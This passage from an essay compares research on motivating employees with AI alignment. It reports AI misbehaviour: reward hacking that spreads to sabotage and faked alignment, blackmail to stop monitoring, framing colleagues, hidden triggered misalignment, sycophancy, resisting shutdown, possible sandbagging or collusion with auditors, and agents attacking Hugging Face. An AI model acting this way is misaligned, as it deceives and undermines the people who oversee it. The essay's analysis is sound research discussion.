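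Russell's supporters can fairly reply that the incidents of 2026 don't refute his proposal, because developers have not built today's leading models that way. Hindustan Times reports that Russell cites the Hugging Face attack as a significant loss of control. He could treat it as evidence that developers need a different method.

They can also argue that the necessary aim is fairly simple. Engineers would only have to make a machine aim to satisfy people's wants, and it could then find out what those wants are. This is more plausible now that language models can describe what a user intends in many situations. If engineers could reliably make that understanding control what a model does, finding out what people want might be most of the remaining work. But o3 cheated even though it could identify its plan as contrary to the user's intention.

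## What makes employees do what is wanted of them?

Employers have always had to deal with agents who understand what they should do and don't do it. The packers at the mail-order firm know the owner wants the right items sent out quickly. If they are working slowly on purpose, explaining this again will not help. Firms therefore have an adoption problem of their own, and managers have tried to solve it with pay, targets, supervision and more interesting work.

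### Working slowly on purpose

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor built his theory of management around this problem. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he claimed that most workmen deliberately did as little as they safely could, in many cases a third to a half of a proper day's work. He had reason to exaggerate, because he wanted factories to adopt his methods, but his explanation of why people work slowly is plausible even if they did more work than he claimed.

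Taylor distinguished natural "soldiering", the ordinary tendency to take it easy, from systematic soldiering, a reasoned response to how employers pay. He once timed an energetic labourer who walked to and from work at three or four miles an hour. At work, the man pushed a loaded wheelbarrow quickly, even uphill, to carry the weight for as short a time as possible, then walked back at about one mile an hour. Taylor thought the man was tiring himself out trying to do no more than a lazy neighbour on the same daily wage.

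Taylor thought that soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, was at its worst under piece rates, even though these pay workers for each item they produce. He blamed employers' fixed idea of how much a workman ought to earn in a day. Suppose the owner pays her packers £1 a parcel and they usually pack 100 parcels a day. One packer speeds up to 150 and earns £150. The owner decides that the job must be easier than she thought and cuts the rate to 70p. The fast packer now earns £105, which is £5 more than she earned at her old pace, for packing 50 more parcels. Her colleagues, who still pack 100, earn £70.

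All the packers therefore have a reason to hide how fast the work can go. Taylor described experienced men teaching younger ones never to do a job faster than it had been done before, and workers studying how slowly they could go while still convincing the employer they were keeping a good pace. After a few cuts in the piece rate, some would hold back their machines when higher output would have taken no extra effort.

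The owner in this example knows what she wants but lacks information about the work. Taylor's remedy was for managers to collect it. They would time each movement, find the quickest of the forty, fifty or a hundred ways people did the job, and train workers to use it. They would then use the results to set each day's task and pay workers well for completing it. Taylor said some companies were paying 30% to 100% more than their neighbours and still earning large dividends.

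An employer can use time study to learn how fast people can work, but it doesn't give workers a reason to trust her. An owner who knows exactly how fast her packers can go is also better placed to cut their rate. Taylor saw this difficulty in firms that paid by the day. He wrote that they could largely stop soldiering by keeping records of each man's output, raising the wages of those who improved and replacing those who fell short, but only if the men were sure that the firm would not then introduce piece rates. He believed that employers and workers had the same true interests. That may be so in the long run, but the packers have to decide how fast to work before they know whether the owner will keep her promise.

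### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

Another theory is that people work harder when someone takes an interest in them. Its most famous evidence comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. In 1924, researchers began testing whether better lighting would raise output there. According to many textbooks, output rose every time they changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it. Writers called this the Hawthorne effect and concluded that attention mattered more than working conditions.

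For decades, nobody analysed the original data properly, and most scholars thought the data no longer existed. The economists Levitt and List found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, as they report in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009). The records cover three departments where women wound coils of wire and assembled relays, a kind of telephone switch.

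The researchers always changed the lighting on a Monday, and output rose sharply from the Saturday before. But it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because output was always very low on Saturdays.

The longer trends are no more impressive. In the first year, output rose to about 10% above its starting level in all three departments, then fell when the experiments stopped for the summer. In the second round, the researchers changed the lighting in only one department. Output there peaked at around 20% above the starting level, but it also rose in the other two departments, and it fell in all three the next summer. The declines therefore look seasonal rather than a response to losing the researchers' attention.

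Levitt and List found hints of a smaller effect. After they allowed for the amount of light and long-term trends, output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before them. This difference disappeared when they also controlled for what was happening in each department and month. They call the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", but that judgement covers only one famous set of experiments and leaves open whether attention improves work elsewhere.

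*Is there a Hawthorne effect?* (Geoffroy, 2019) describes a later, informal test that probably contributed to the legend. Two women assembled relays while an experimenter dimmed their lights almost to the level of moonlight. They kept up their output surprisingly well at first, but in the dimmest light it dropped sharply and they objected.

### Pay and the people in the room

The plant's next experiments varied rest breaks, working hours and pay. In the best known, a small group of women assembled relays in a separate room, where their weekly output rose from about 2,400 relays each to about 3,000 in two years. The researchers Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson credited friendly supervision. But Geoffroy points out that the two least productive women left the group early, and that one of their replacements was the fastest assembler in the department. She supported her family and urged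 the others on every day. In interviews many years later, two of the workers and an observer said that money explained the increase.

A second experiment tested pay more directly. At first, the pay of five relay assemblers depended on the output of their whole department. The researchers then made it depend on the five women's output alone.

| Pay depended on | Average output (relays) | Compared with the start |
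|---|---|---|
| The whole department | 1,634 | 100% |
| The five women | 1,840 | 112.6% |
| The whole department again | 1,366 | 83.6% |

The researchers went back to the old scheme because other workers in the department were jealous. Output then fell well below its starting level, which Geoffroy takes as a sign of discontent. If he is right, withdrawing a reward can leave output lower than it was before the reward was introduced. But the study had only five women and no comparison group, and output at the plant also varied with the seasons, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

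### The bank wiring room

In 1931 and 1932, researchers watched 14 men assemble telephone switching equipment in what they called the bank wiring room. The men would have earned more by producing more, and Geoffroy reports that they could have raised their output by 15% to 20% without much extra effort. They didn't, because they had their own idea of a fair day's work, about 6,000 to 6,600 connections, and enforced it. Anyone who did much more risked insults, exclusion or a blow on the arm. The group also criticised men who did too little and forbade members to inform on each other to the supervisors.

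The men said that if they produced more, management would raise the quota. Taylor explained systematic soldiering the same way. The men had good reason to be nervous, since it was the middle of the Depression, and Levitt and List mention that nearly all the women in the relay experiments were given notice in June 1932.

Geoffroy concludes that pay and managerial discipline can fully explain the gains at Hawthorne. The pay scheme in the bank wiring room rewarded extra work, so the scheme alone doesn't explain why the men there limited their output. Their behavior fits Geoffroy's conclusion better if we consider what they expected to happen to the scheme once they responded to it. The women in the relay rooms may have trusted management more, or expected the experiment to protect them. Each room had only a handful of people, so nobody can say which differences mattered.

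This is awkward for the strong form of the reduction claim, because the men knew that management wanted more switches and the pay scheme rewarded them for making more. A defender could fairly reply that the scheme was badly specified because it didn't protect the men from a higher quota. But a written guarantee would work only if the men believed it, and the better they understood that management wanted cheap labour, the less reason they had to believe it.

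### Specific, difficult goals

A supervisor can also tell people exactly how much to do. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built goal-setting theory on the finding that specific, difficult goals lead to better performance than vague or easy ones. The theory has unusually broad support. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues attacked it in a well-known 2009 paper, *Goals Gone Wild*, but they accept that hundreds of experiments with dozens of tasks on four continents have confirmed it.

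A packer told only to do her best can decide at any point that she has done so. If her goal is 120 parcels and she has packed 90, she knows she is 30 short. A difficult goal makes the gap larger, which encourages her to work harder and longer. With a specific goal, she also knows what to concentrate on, and her supervisor has a clear standard for judging the result.

Locke and Latham say that performance rises steadily with the difficulty of the goal, provided the person is committed to it, can reach it and has no conflicting goals. They make an exception for some complex tasks. In a simulation of air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning the job. In such cases they recommend learning goals. The owner might ask a new packer to find three safe ways to wrap a teapot before expecting her to wrap 40 in a day.

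Because the theory applies to people who are already committed to a goal, it explains how to get more from them but is less useful for explaining how people come to adopt a goal. The men in the bank wiring room had not accepted management's goal. One thing employers can do is let people help to set their own goals, which tends to make them more committed. But Ordóñez and colleagues warn that people may then choose goals that are easy to reach.

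### What else goals do

Ordóñez and colleagues argue that goals cause harm for the same reasons that they work. In an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger (1990), students corrected a paragraph supposedly meant for their business college's brochure. It contained grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told vaguely to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given the explicit goal of correcting one kind. The students with explicit goals failed by concentrating on what the experimenters had asked for, not by disobeying, much like a worker whose job description leaves something out.

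Setting goals for everything that matters does not always solve this. In another experiment, people choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people favour whichever goals are easier to achieve and measure.

Some of their company cases are more clearly failures of adoption. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears required its car repair staff to bring in $147 an hour, and they responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Employees of the computer firm MiniScribe shipped bricks instead of disk drives to meet a shipping target. The employees can't have thought that customers, or an honest employer, wanted this. The targets were faulty, like the rewards in Kerr's cases, but the employees also knew what an honest reading of the targets would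 require.

Scandals are weak evidence about the effects of goals in general. We hear about the firms where things went wrong, but not about those that set equally demanding targets without fraud. Sears and MiniScribe might also have had dishonest managers or poor oversight. An experiment can separate the effect of the goal from these other influences.

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma carried out such an experiment in 2004. They gave people an opportunity to misrepresent their performance, and found that those with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate it than those without one, especially if they had narrowly missed the goal. This could be because a near miss needs only a small lie. A packer with a goal of 120 who has packed 119 can add one to her count and still feel almost honest, whereas one who has packed 80 would have to add 40.

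Financial rewards for reaching a goal and lax oversight can each make cheating more tempting. But the experiment also raises the possibility that some of the improvement reported under difficult goals is false, because people may overstate what they have done. This is a much bigger worry in an office where employees report their own hours than in a laboratory where the experimenter counts the answers.

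### Locke and Latham's defence

In 2006, Latham and Locke discussed ten pitfalls of goal setting, including dishonesty, and suggested a remedy for each. They recommended that companies set up control systems, that chief executives set an ethical example, and that firms dismiss cheats however much money they bring in. Ordóñez and colleagues find these remedies too optimistic and say many are untested. They see cheating as a predictable result of specific, challenging goals that can't be blamed on a few bad employees.

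Locke and Latham replied in 2009, asking in their article's title whether their attackers had "abandoned good scholarship". They objected in particular to generalizing from anecdotes. That objection is reasonable for the Sears and MiniScribe cases, but it doesn't apply to the experiments on proofreading and overstated results.

Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides think that goals strongly affect what people do, which is why a bad goal can do damage. They disagree about how often the damage outweighs the benefit, and neither has counted successes and failures across ordinary firms. Most research on goals has used simple tasks with a clear measure, such as solving anagrams or making sales. Ordóñez and colleagues expect the most harm in complex work, where people depend on each other, supervisors can't easily check results and cheating is possible. The evidence that goals work is therefore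 strongest for jobs like packing parcels, and we should be more careful about applying it to jobs like calming an angry customer.

"Goals Gone Wild" suggests ten questions for managers to ask before setting a goal. Some concern the goal, such as whether it leaves out anything important or encourages people to neglect the long term. Others concern the people who will pursue it, such as whether they already enjoy the work. This matters because a goal or reward may change why people do a job as well as how hard they work at it.

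### When a reward makes work less interesting

Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do a task for its own sake. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan made it central to self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that they act by their own choice, that they are good at what they do, and that they are connected to others. According to the theory, the effect of a reward depends partly on how people interpret it. A clerk who receives a bonus for handling a difficult complaint may become more interested in her work if she takes the bonus as a sign that she did well, but less interested if she feels it is an attempt to control her.

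Psychologists often test this by rewarding some people, but not others, for doing an enjoyable task such as a puzzle. Later they leave everyone alone with the puzzle and other things to do. If the rewarded people spend less time on the puzzle than the others, the reward seems to have weakened their intrinsic motivation. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined the results of many such experiments and found that people who expected a tangible reward, such as money, tended to lose interest afterwards, while praise tended to increase interest. Ordóñez and colleagues cite several studies in which goals also reduced intrinsic motivation.

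Other psychologists, including Judy Cameron and Robert Eisenberger, thought that Deci and his colleagues had exaggerated the danger. They argued that rewards do harm only in limited circumstances, which employers can usually avoid. The kind of task clearly matters, because someone who enjoyed solving puzzles may lose interest when the payments end, while a packer who never enjoyed packing parcels has little interest to lose.

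These experiments also measure what people do without pay, which employers may not need to know. The owner will keep paying her staff, so she cares more about how well they work when they are paid. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford found that people with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better even when there were also incentives. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of work, and incentives better predicted its quantity.

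Much of this evidence is correlational, so some people may enjoy their work because they are good at it. Still, the evidence suggests that the owner could reasonably pay packers partly by the parcel and be more cautious about paying clerks by the complaint. She may be tempted to rely on bonuses for both if, like the Citibank managers, she thinks external rewards matter more to her staff than the staff say they do.

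### What workers have to bring with them

An employer can also choose different people or change the job. The Army's wartime tests for pilot training are strong evidence that selection can work when the problem is ability. Selecting for willingness is harder, because applicants know which answers an employer would like. Meta-analyses that link autonomy to motivation and job satisfaction support changing the job to give people more control over their work, although satisfied employees do not always produce more.

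Each method depends on something that workers already have:

| Method | Support for it | What the worker must bring |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Strong for ability, less certain for honesty and effort | The qualities the employer is looking for |
| Goals | Very strong for simple tasks with clear measures | Commitment to the goal |
| Pay | Good for the quantity of work, weaker for quality | A desire for money and trust that the terms will last |
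| Group norms | Vivid, but from close observation of small groups | Concern about what colleagues think |
| Job design | Good for motivation and satisfaction | Interest in the work or a wish to use one's own judgement |

Of the ways to motivate employees, pay depends least on their character. It can work on someone who doesn't care about the firm or its customers, as long as she wants money and believes she will get it. But employers can only pay for what they can check, and an employee who wants only the money has no reason to do the rest. Goals have a similar limit, since someone committed only to the number can meet it in ways that defeat its purpose.

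Norms and interest in the work can extend to things that nobody checks, but employers have less control over these motives. The loyalty that kept the men in the bank wiring room from informing on each other might have led them to help a colleague who was falling behind, if they had trusted the firm. The owner can choose considerate people, treat them fairly and give them work worth doing. She can also avoid setting demanding individual goals, which may make people less willing to help their colleagues. But a packer who corrects the address on someone else's parcel is acting mostly on motives she had before she took the job.

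## Does evidence about employees carry over to AI systems?

Much of what psychologists know about employees depends on the motives people bring to a job, so we have to ask what an AI system has in place of those motives before applying that knowledge to it.

Some alignment researchers have asked what is hard about AI that isn't also hard about companies and governments. They see people in all these cases making a lasting change to an intelligent system so that it will keep working towards a goal. A founder sets the rules for promotion, a government establishes property rights, and a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies. None of them can build in what they ultimately want, so they settle for a proxy. The system may also find options they overlooked, as firms do when they lobby the government that regulates them.

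On this view, many apparent differences are matters of degree. AI may act faster than people can correct it, but a company can also grow faster than its founder can rethink its goals. These researchers settle on precision as the difference. A founder doesn't need a theory of what an agent is or what it means to value something, because the people she hires are already agents with values. Someone who builds an AI system from basic parts may need a theory of both.

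That answer applies better to a machine designed from scratch than to a language model, which gets much of its structure from human writing. But it explains why sound management research can still leave out what AI developers most need, since the researchers never had to find out how to produce a worker who cares about anything.

A management method can also raise performance without improving alignment. Frequent trial and error and specific, difficult goals for staff both make a company better at pursuing almost any aim, including one its founder would oppose. Evidence that a method raises performance is therefore not evidence that it gets an agent to adopt the principal's aims.

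### Taylorism as a solution

One participant in an online discussion of this question offered Taylor's scientific management as a case where formal methods had already aligned intelligent agents. Taylor took nearly all the decisions out of a job, so the worker only had to recognise objects and move them. The participant suggested starting with an AI system that makes no decisions, then proving that particular kinds of decision are safe to give it.

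Another participant replied that Taylorism was an alignment failure because it provoked union action, which managers may have thought worse than the inefficiency they started with. The first participant answered that the unions already existed and had their own aims. Workers could organise because they had lives outside the factory, unlike a machine that makes no decisions.

An agent with no decisions to make is easy to align because there is little left to align. The owner of the mail-order firm wants an assistant for the complaints that no procedure covers, so she would have to let it make the kind of decisions that Taylor took away from workers. The reply about unions is also only half right. The men in the bank wiring room didn't need a union or a meeting after work to limit their output, because they could see and talk to each other all day.

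### Training an agent instead of hiring one

An employer chooses among people whose characters are already formed and gives them reasons to do what she wants, whereas an AI developer changes the agent itself. Paying packers by the parcel, for example, works only if they want money and believe the rate will last. Training does not require an AI system to want the reward or believe it will continue, because training directly makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

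Incentive theory looks more promising for machines than for people. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. They train two models together. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to send for an expensive check. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that either model thinks about rewards.

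Some invented numbers illustrate a surprising consequence of their equations. Suppose bluffing is worth 2 points to the solver, because its earlier training favoured confident answers, and passing the check earns 10 points more than failing it. Bluffing is then worthwhile only while the auditor checks fewer than 2/10, or 20%, of answers. The auditor gains 8 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false alarm. It also loses 1 point for every check. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while fewer than (8 − 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%, of answers are honest. The two models are in balance when the auditor checks 20% of answers and the solver is honest 70% of the time.

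If the solver's penalty is doubled, so that passing earns 20 points more than failing, the auditor checks less often at the new balance, only 10% of the time, but the solver is still honest 70% of the time. To get more honesty, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from 8 points to 18 would increase honesty to 85%.

Neither model reaches such a balance on its own, so Agarwal and colleagues add a controller that keeps trying different sets of rewards and favours those that lead to good outcomes. In programming tests with a small language model, this gave up to 52% fewer confident wrong answers than the best alternatives. On a separate set of problems, it gave 32% fewer than a simple fixed reward. A solver trained without an auditor declined to answer almost every question.

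The controller changes the terms in response to how the agents behave, which is what the men in the bank wiring room feared management would do. But this experiment didn't depend on the solver's trust, since each round of training changed the solver itself. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a more capable model might recognise that it was in training and underperform on purpose, or collude with its auditor.

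Their method, like pay, works only if somebody can tell good work from bad. Programmers can check code by running it, but the owner often can't tell whether a soothing reply to a customer was also true. In those cases she needs an assistant that behaves well even when she can't check its work.

### When the right reward teaches too little

Even an exactly specified reward can backfire. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers usually build such a ratio into the training by penalizing a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. The alternative is to train the network without the ratio and adjust its predictions afterwards.

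Adjusting afterwards worked better even when judged by the 99-to-1 standard. Its average loss over five runs was 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the machine trained on that standard. The same was true in all seven comparisons, which included other diseases and photographs of cats and maple trees.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two tasks that the reward controls at once, learning what an X-ray shows and choosing what to report. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, the report that minimises the weighted loss is

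p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

| True chance of pneumonia | Best report under the 99-to-1 penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

The penalty correctly makes the machine cautious. But a machine that can't tell the first patient from the third gains little by learning the difference, because it would still report nearly the same number for both. A clerk told that overlooking a legal threat is 99 times worse than a false alarm might likewise forward every angry letter and never learn to recognise a real threat.

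The effect was small in some cases, and for two of the diseases the final diagnoses were no better on average. A defender of the reduction claim can also argue that the remedy is a single formula, which is routine engineering. That seems fair, and the result doesn't refute the strong form of the claim. But it removes one reason for confidence in the claim, because these engineers knew precisely what they wanted, expressed it correctly, and got a worse machine by training it directly on that goal.

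### Does learning to cheat spread?

People and AI systems can also learn more from rewards than anyone intended. An employer whose clerk has learned to pad her expenses might wonder whether she will cheat in other ways. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid studied a similar question in language models, using coding tasks from the company's own training. The models that learned to exploit loopholes in the scoring also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

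The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the models that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The models still exploited them, but this permission, known as inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. The reward and the exploits were the same in both cases, so what the models learned must have depended partly on how the instructions presented the exploits.

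Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in an open model, Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail and a trick would pass. They then put it in invented situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Learning the tricks made the model more likely to do such things. When the instructions had called the tricks acceptable, the model was about as likely to do them as models that had never learned the tricks.

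They also tried to change the model's view of reward hacking before training it on the tricks, by having it read about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned the tricks, it behaved worse than models that had read no such documents and received no permission. Similarly, job applicants' answers about whether they agree with a company's values may be a poor guide to how the job will change them.

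In research on human motivation too, the meaning of a reward seems to matter as well as its size. But those experiments measured whether people kept doing puzzles, which is very different from blackmail. The mechanism may also differ, since people may resent being controlled, while a model may only have learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things.

It is also unclear how often learning to cheat leads to wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiments with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Their models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The worst model framed its colleague in 71% of trials but did little wrong in most of the other tests. According to Jose and Stastny, permission to cheat made no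 measurable difference to the models in that study.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that cheating on tasks hardly spread to other behavior. They trained two models on a wide variety of tasks with loopholes, and one often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Neither model then did noticeably worse on the tests Anthropic had used. Yudelson and Ivanov also told a model during training that reward hacking was terrible and evil, which should have made it behave worse if breaking a rule is what corrupts a model. The cheating dipped but soon recovered, and it still didn't spread. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a new character.

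These results suggest that cheating can spread, but nobody has established under what conditions. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of introducing the tricks, and any of these differences could explain why their results disagree.

Giving a model permission to misbehave during training may also hide some of its misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers to trivia questions under instructions that told it to do so. It behaved well under ordinary instructions, but when the training instructions were used again, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

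Employees also behave differently in different settings, but an employer can usually guess which settings are risky, such as a cash till that nobody watches. With an AI system, the risky setting may be hard to guess, such as any conversation about fish. Dubiński and colleagues think Anthropic's method may leave less hidden misbehaviour than theirs, because Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, both features reduced the problem but did not remove it.

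### The wish for approval

Selection and training matter less if the agent already cares what people think of it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most people care what others think of them, and that this explains much of the disagreement about how hard alignment will be. In his account, the human brain has a built-in source of reward, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes us feel good when someone we are paying attention to seems pleased with us. The feeling extends to people who aren't there, because we imagine what they would think.

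That would explain why the packer corrected the wrongly addressed parcel even though nobody saw her do it. She can take pride in being someone her friends would admire. Byrnes contrasts this kind of motive with what he expects from a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, which is different from wanting to follow them and would give it a reason to deceive her. The flattering version of GPT-4o is consistent with this account.

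Byrnes thinks that whether future AI will have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build it. Systems that learn mainly from rewards won't have it unless programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how. Language models show some of the behaviour because they learn by imitating people. Pessimists think this imitation is fake or fragile and will break down in more capable models. Byrnes takes no side, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

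His theory of the brain is partly conjecture, and nobody has confirmed that the groups of cells it relies on work as he proposes. The point about employees doesn't depend on the theory, because people plainly do follow some norms when they are alone. But the desire for approval doesn't always benefit the employer, as the bank wiring room showed. An AI system without social motives would lack the packer's conscience, but it would also have no wish to please its colleagues by working slowly.

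### What a model might inherit from human writing

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives reasons to expect more than imitation from AI systems. A language model has to learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness very early in training, before developers reward it for either. It is easier to turn a concept into a motive when the model already has the concept. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness this way, because they had no concept of it.

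He grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But he complains that people who worry about AI count every strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard, and don't count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. The complaint is reasonable, and it also applies to the incidents of 2026. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, objected to manipulating a researcher.

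The same incident shows why inheriting some human motives may not be enough. An employee who refuses to trick a researcher but willingly breaks into the researcher's computers would be very odd, and a manager's experience with people would not prepare her for him. Selection tests depend on certain traits going together in people. For example, an applicant who is careful with money is probably also careful with keys. Nobody has shown that the same traits go together in language models.

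Carlsmith, however, doesn't think safety requires human-like motives. An image classifier can work well without seeing cats the way we do, and an AI system might reliably refuse to deceive people or seize power for reasons we would find alien. It would only have to refuse in the situations that actually arise, which is a lower and more realistic standard than sharing all our values. But the stranger an AI system's motives are, the less evidence about employees helps us predict where those motives will fail. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems cleverer than we are.

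### Outside lives, copies and supervisors

An employee can resign, join a union or go home to people who disapprove of what her boss asks her to do. She also needs her wages and could end up in court. These facts limit what an employer can make her do, but they also give the employer influence over her. The owner's AI assistant earns nothing, can't resign and would be pointless to sue, so much of what keeps employees honest has no obvious counterpart in its case.

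AI systems may have something to lose and others to conspire with. Carlsmith notes that models in tests have resisted being shut down, though usually to finish a task or for some other purpose that people can recognise. AI systems can also coordinate without a life outside work, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face together. The participant who defended Taylorism assumed that coordination requires such a life, which certainly helps people coordinate.

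Copying makes a bigger difference. Suppose that one clerk in twenty steals, and an owner hires ten clerks who don't know each other. She may well hire one thief, but almost certainly not ten, and the honest clerks may report the thief. If she instead runs ten copies of an assistant that has a one-in-twenty chance of being dishonest, there is a one-in-twenty chance that all ten are dishonest. Having one copy check another therefore doesn't give her an independent check.

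Copies also have an advantage, because a developer can test a model in ways the owner can't test an applicant. Before anyone relies on the model, the developer can put it through 10,000 difficult conversations, wipe its memory after each one and change a single word to see what happens. If the tests cover the right situations, the developer could learn more about the model than any employer learns about her staff, although the experiment with the fish recipes shows how easy it is to miss the right situation.

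Evidence about employees may help least with supervision in future. People have long managed to employ agents who know more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can ask another surgeon, and the hospital and the courts can do the same. These arrangements work because there are other experts with their own reputations and interests. If AI systems become more capable than everyone who supervises them, the only available experts may be other AI systems, possibly copies of the one being supervised.

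The speed of AI systems adds to the difficulty, because psychologists who study employees have rarely had to ask how a principal should direct an agent that acts thousands of times faster than she can think. A badly run company seldom goes wrong overnight. It can't move much faster than the people in it, so its founder has time to notice that she set the wrong goal. An AI system could do a great deal of damage while its principal was still reconsidering.

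The table lists the main findings about workers with the conditions they depend on. The match between each finding and the evidence on AI is inferred, because hardly anyone has tested workers and AI systems in the same way.

| Finding about workers | What it depends on | Do AI systems meet the condition? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards draw effort towards whatever the employer measures | The agent responds to rewards | Yes, perhaps more fully than people | Both models trained by Yudelson and Ivanov learned to cheat for reward |
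| Workers hold back if good work will raise the quota | They foresee the change and care about it | Not in ordinary training, but capable models might | Agarwal and colleagues changed rewards repeatedly and still got better results |
| Specific, difficult goals improve performance | Commitment to the goal | Partly | o3 pursued high scores but ignored instructions about how to get them |
| A reward's effect depends on how people interpret it | The agent learns something from the context of the reward | In some models | Jose and Stastny found that permission stopped cheating from spreading, but it made no measurable difference in the models tested by Golechha and colleagues |
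| Norms govern work that nobody checks | Concern for what others think | Disputed | Language models imitate this concern, but Byrnes leaves open whether it will last |
| Staff fill the gaps in a job description | Shared concepts, and a wish to use them for the employer | The concepts largely, the wish unreliably | Carlsmith on human concepts in language models, and the Hugging Face attack |
| Several supervisors judge better than one | Their errors are at least partly independent | Not when the supervisors are copies | No direct test, but it follows from how averaging works |
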